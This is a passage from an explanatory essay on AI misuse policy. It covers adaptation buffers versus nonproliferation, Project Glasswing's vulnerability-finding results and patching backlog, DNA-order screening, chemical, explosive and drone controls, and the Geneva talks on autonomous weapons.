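Encryption was also much easier to reproduce than a leading AI model. One skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so there are few developers to regulate. An agreement among the governments that control them is at least conceivable, which it never was for encryption.

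Delaying access matters more for AI than it did for encryption. Someone who obtained a strong encryption program in 1995 could use it for years, and it would have been just as useful if they had obtained it later. An AI model for hacking becomes less useful as defenders repair their software, so even a five-month delay could make a difference.

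## What can be done with the delay, and what can be controlled besides the AI?

A few months' delay in the spread of an AI ability helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Defenders can use that time to repair software or stockpile medical equipment. Governments can also restrict the other things a weapon needs, such as DNA or explosives, and agree on rules for using weapons they can no longer keep from others.

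### Adaptation buffers and lasting nonproliferation

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will give attackers a new ability, and ends when that ability is widely available. In the meantime, a government could prepare power grid operators for AI-driven attacks, pay for defensive software built on the best models, or fund vaccines that work against many strains. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind, alongside changing or restricting the AI itself.

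Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for nonproliferation. The paper warns that AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it much easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and argues that states should keep such abilities out of their hands. By Toner's account, it proposes doing this indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards. It deals with rival great powers separately, through deterrence.

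A barrier lasts only if the dangerous ability keeps requiring something scarce. Nuclear weapons do, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. She thinks AI resembles that world. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Chip controls can therefore slow developers of the newest models, but they cannot permanently stop someone who needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to attack a power grid.

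Toner's assumption has held up well for hacking, since open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. The case for lasting restriction is stronger where preparation takes longer than the buffer. Even in the emergency of 2020, the first Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. Toner concedes that several threats might arrive at once, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already released much better at hacking. But restrictions would not last longer just because people needed more time to prepare.

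The two sides disagree less about the next year or two. Toner supports delaying the open release of new abilities, and finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. She would put most of the effort into preparing for the delay to end.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of this idea. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. The founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June to the first 50 or so.

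Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because companies can repair their own products without telling anyone. They can follow Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which many other programs depend on. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

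| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers released roughly three patches a day over this period, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. This estimate is probably too high, because no one had independently checked 3,225 of the reports, and some will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

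Patching is limited by the people available to do it. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports at one in the morning about radare2, a program of over a million lines that pancake maintains largely alone as a hobby. The reports were well written, and pancake found no false alarms among them. The project's policy was to disclose and fix any known flaw within 24 hours.

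Companies with paid staff patch flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that runs its own AI scanner, explains that the 217 are flaws Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. That broader count was 421 in early September, so maintainers released about 200 more patches in two months.

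VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings is more convincing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

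VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

### How large the lead was and how long it lasted

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

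The advance in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. At curl, where the team had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

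The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objecting that Anthropic asks people to trust data it will not release. He may be right about finding flaws, but that would not undermine the decision to withhold the model, because its clearest advance was in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders benefit too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves hours of checking.

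How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted depends on which rival it is compared with. By 14 May, five weeks after the launch, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The lead may have lasted longer than that, because Epoch AI found that some comparisons with OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. It ranked the version that the partners received well ahead. An attacker who needed open weights had to wait about seven months, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

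By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a patch comes sooner, they publish about 45 days after its release, so that users have time to install it. A well-run company could find a flaw, repair it and distribute the fix within seven months, but hardly within five weeks. Many users would still be exposed, because they install updates late or never. Anthropic noted in June that a large part of the real harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

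Since August, Anthropic has also tried to let more defenders benefit from its strongest model without direct access to it. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but it cannot prompt the model to write an attack. The list would still be valuable to an attacker, so the scanner has to confirm that customers own the code they submit. Ownership is harder to confirm for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

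### Screening DNA orders

One possible barrier to biological weapons is control over the supply of genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large ones do so voluntarily. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Toner cites as a model, led to rules that steered federally funded researchers towards companies that screen. President Trump rescinded the order, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules.

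Voluntary screening has had large gaps. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, MIT researchers obtained pieces of the 1918 flu virus, harmless by themselves, from 36 of 38 companies. AI played no part in this failure, and better screening could prevent much of it.

AI does weaken screening in another way. Screening programs look for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but it may still work. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that toxins redesigned this way often got past the screening programs, though they had tested this only on computers. They had warned the programs' suppliers before publishing, which gave defenders a small adaptation buffer. Defenders used it to update the programs, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

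People who use AI still have to get the DNA from somewhere. A novice without a laboratory would probably have to order it, and few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks, even with AI and all the materials, which researchers supplied. Screening orders does much less against a state institute that already keeps dangerous viruses in its freezers or owns a machine that makes DNA. Governments could require manufacturers to build screening into these machines, but a skilled owner might remove it, as with any other lock on a machine the buyer owns.

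### Chemicals, explosives and drone parts

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, and many states also license exports of ingredients for chemical weapons. These controls rely heavily on lists, and AI can propose unlisted toxic molecules far faster than the treaty's members update theirs. The members took until June 2020 to add the family of nerve agents used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

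The treaty partly addresses this problem by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, but customs officers still need a list. Most of the practical difficulties of making and handling a poison also remain despite AI, and suppliers can still notice an odd customer who orders a large quantity of an ingredient.

AI weakens controls on explosives even less. Since 2021, EU law has barred the general public from buying certain ingredients above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. Bomb-making instructions were on the internet long before chatbots, so refusing to sell someone the ingredients is as useful as it was before.

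For drones, AI weakens the bottleneck indirectly, by making each explosive charge more likely to hit. According to CSIS figures from Ukraine, autonomous navigation lets the same stock of explosives produce at least four times as many hits. An army short of shells would gain a great deal, and so would a militia with a few kilograms of stolen explosives.

The same reasoning applies to drone parts, which are already hard to control, as the failure of China's ban on sales to Ukraine shows. Export controls can make a million drones more expensive and slower to build, which matters in a long war. But they will rarely stop a group that needs only twenty, and AI reduces the number a group needs.

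### Defences against hacking and drones

Some defences work even when the attacker has AI. In cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends familiar measures that do not depend on any single patch, such as asking users for a second proof of identity and keeping detailed logs. Patching is also more urgent now that models can turn a published fix into an attack, so a hospital that used to wait a month to test an update may now have only days.

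AI weakens jamming more than any other counter-drone defence, because of the aiming modules. Physical barriers work whether a person or AI is steering the drone. Ukrainian troops, for example, hang nets over roads near the front to stop small drones. Ukraine also uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each against Russian attack drones that cost many times more, and AI guidance can help the interceptors too.

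Nets and interceptors can protect a road, a power station or a stadium, but not every street in a city. They also take money and trained people, which poorer countries and small towns may not have when the delay ends.

### Rules on use and the talks in Geneva

Governments that cannot withhold a technology can still forbid some ways of using it. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the case for doing this with autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that people who use such weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. Existing law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it has no specific rules on how much control a person must keep over such a weapon.

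States have discussed such rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. An expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ending a three-year round of work, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. An earlier draft, quoted by ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The week before the adoption, the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

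The convention's members met in Geneva in November and agreed on the 21st to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States for the weak wording. The convention works by consensus, so any member can stop a decision.

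Supporters of a binding treaty want rules that states must follow even when they are inconvenient. More military powers might accept a voluntary text, but they could ignore it with few consequences. States that want binding rules could also write a treaty among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Members might also leave, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

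A rule's wording matters as much as its legal force. In the July attack in Zaporizhzhia, operators reportedly chose the petrol station and the software chose the final target. Russia could argue that choosing the station was enough human judgment, while Ukraine could reply that nobody had decided to strike the final target. A rule that does not settle such a case would let armies interpret it as they like.

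A clear, binding rule would do little against a militia, but it could help companies that sell AI to armies. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause partly to exclude lethal autonomous warfare. If the United States joined a treaty that banned weapons without adequate human control, using them would no longer be lawful, and Anthropic could accept the clause without giving up that restriction.
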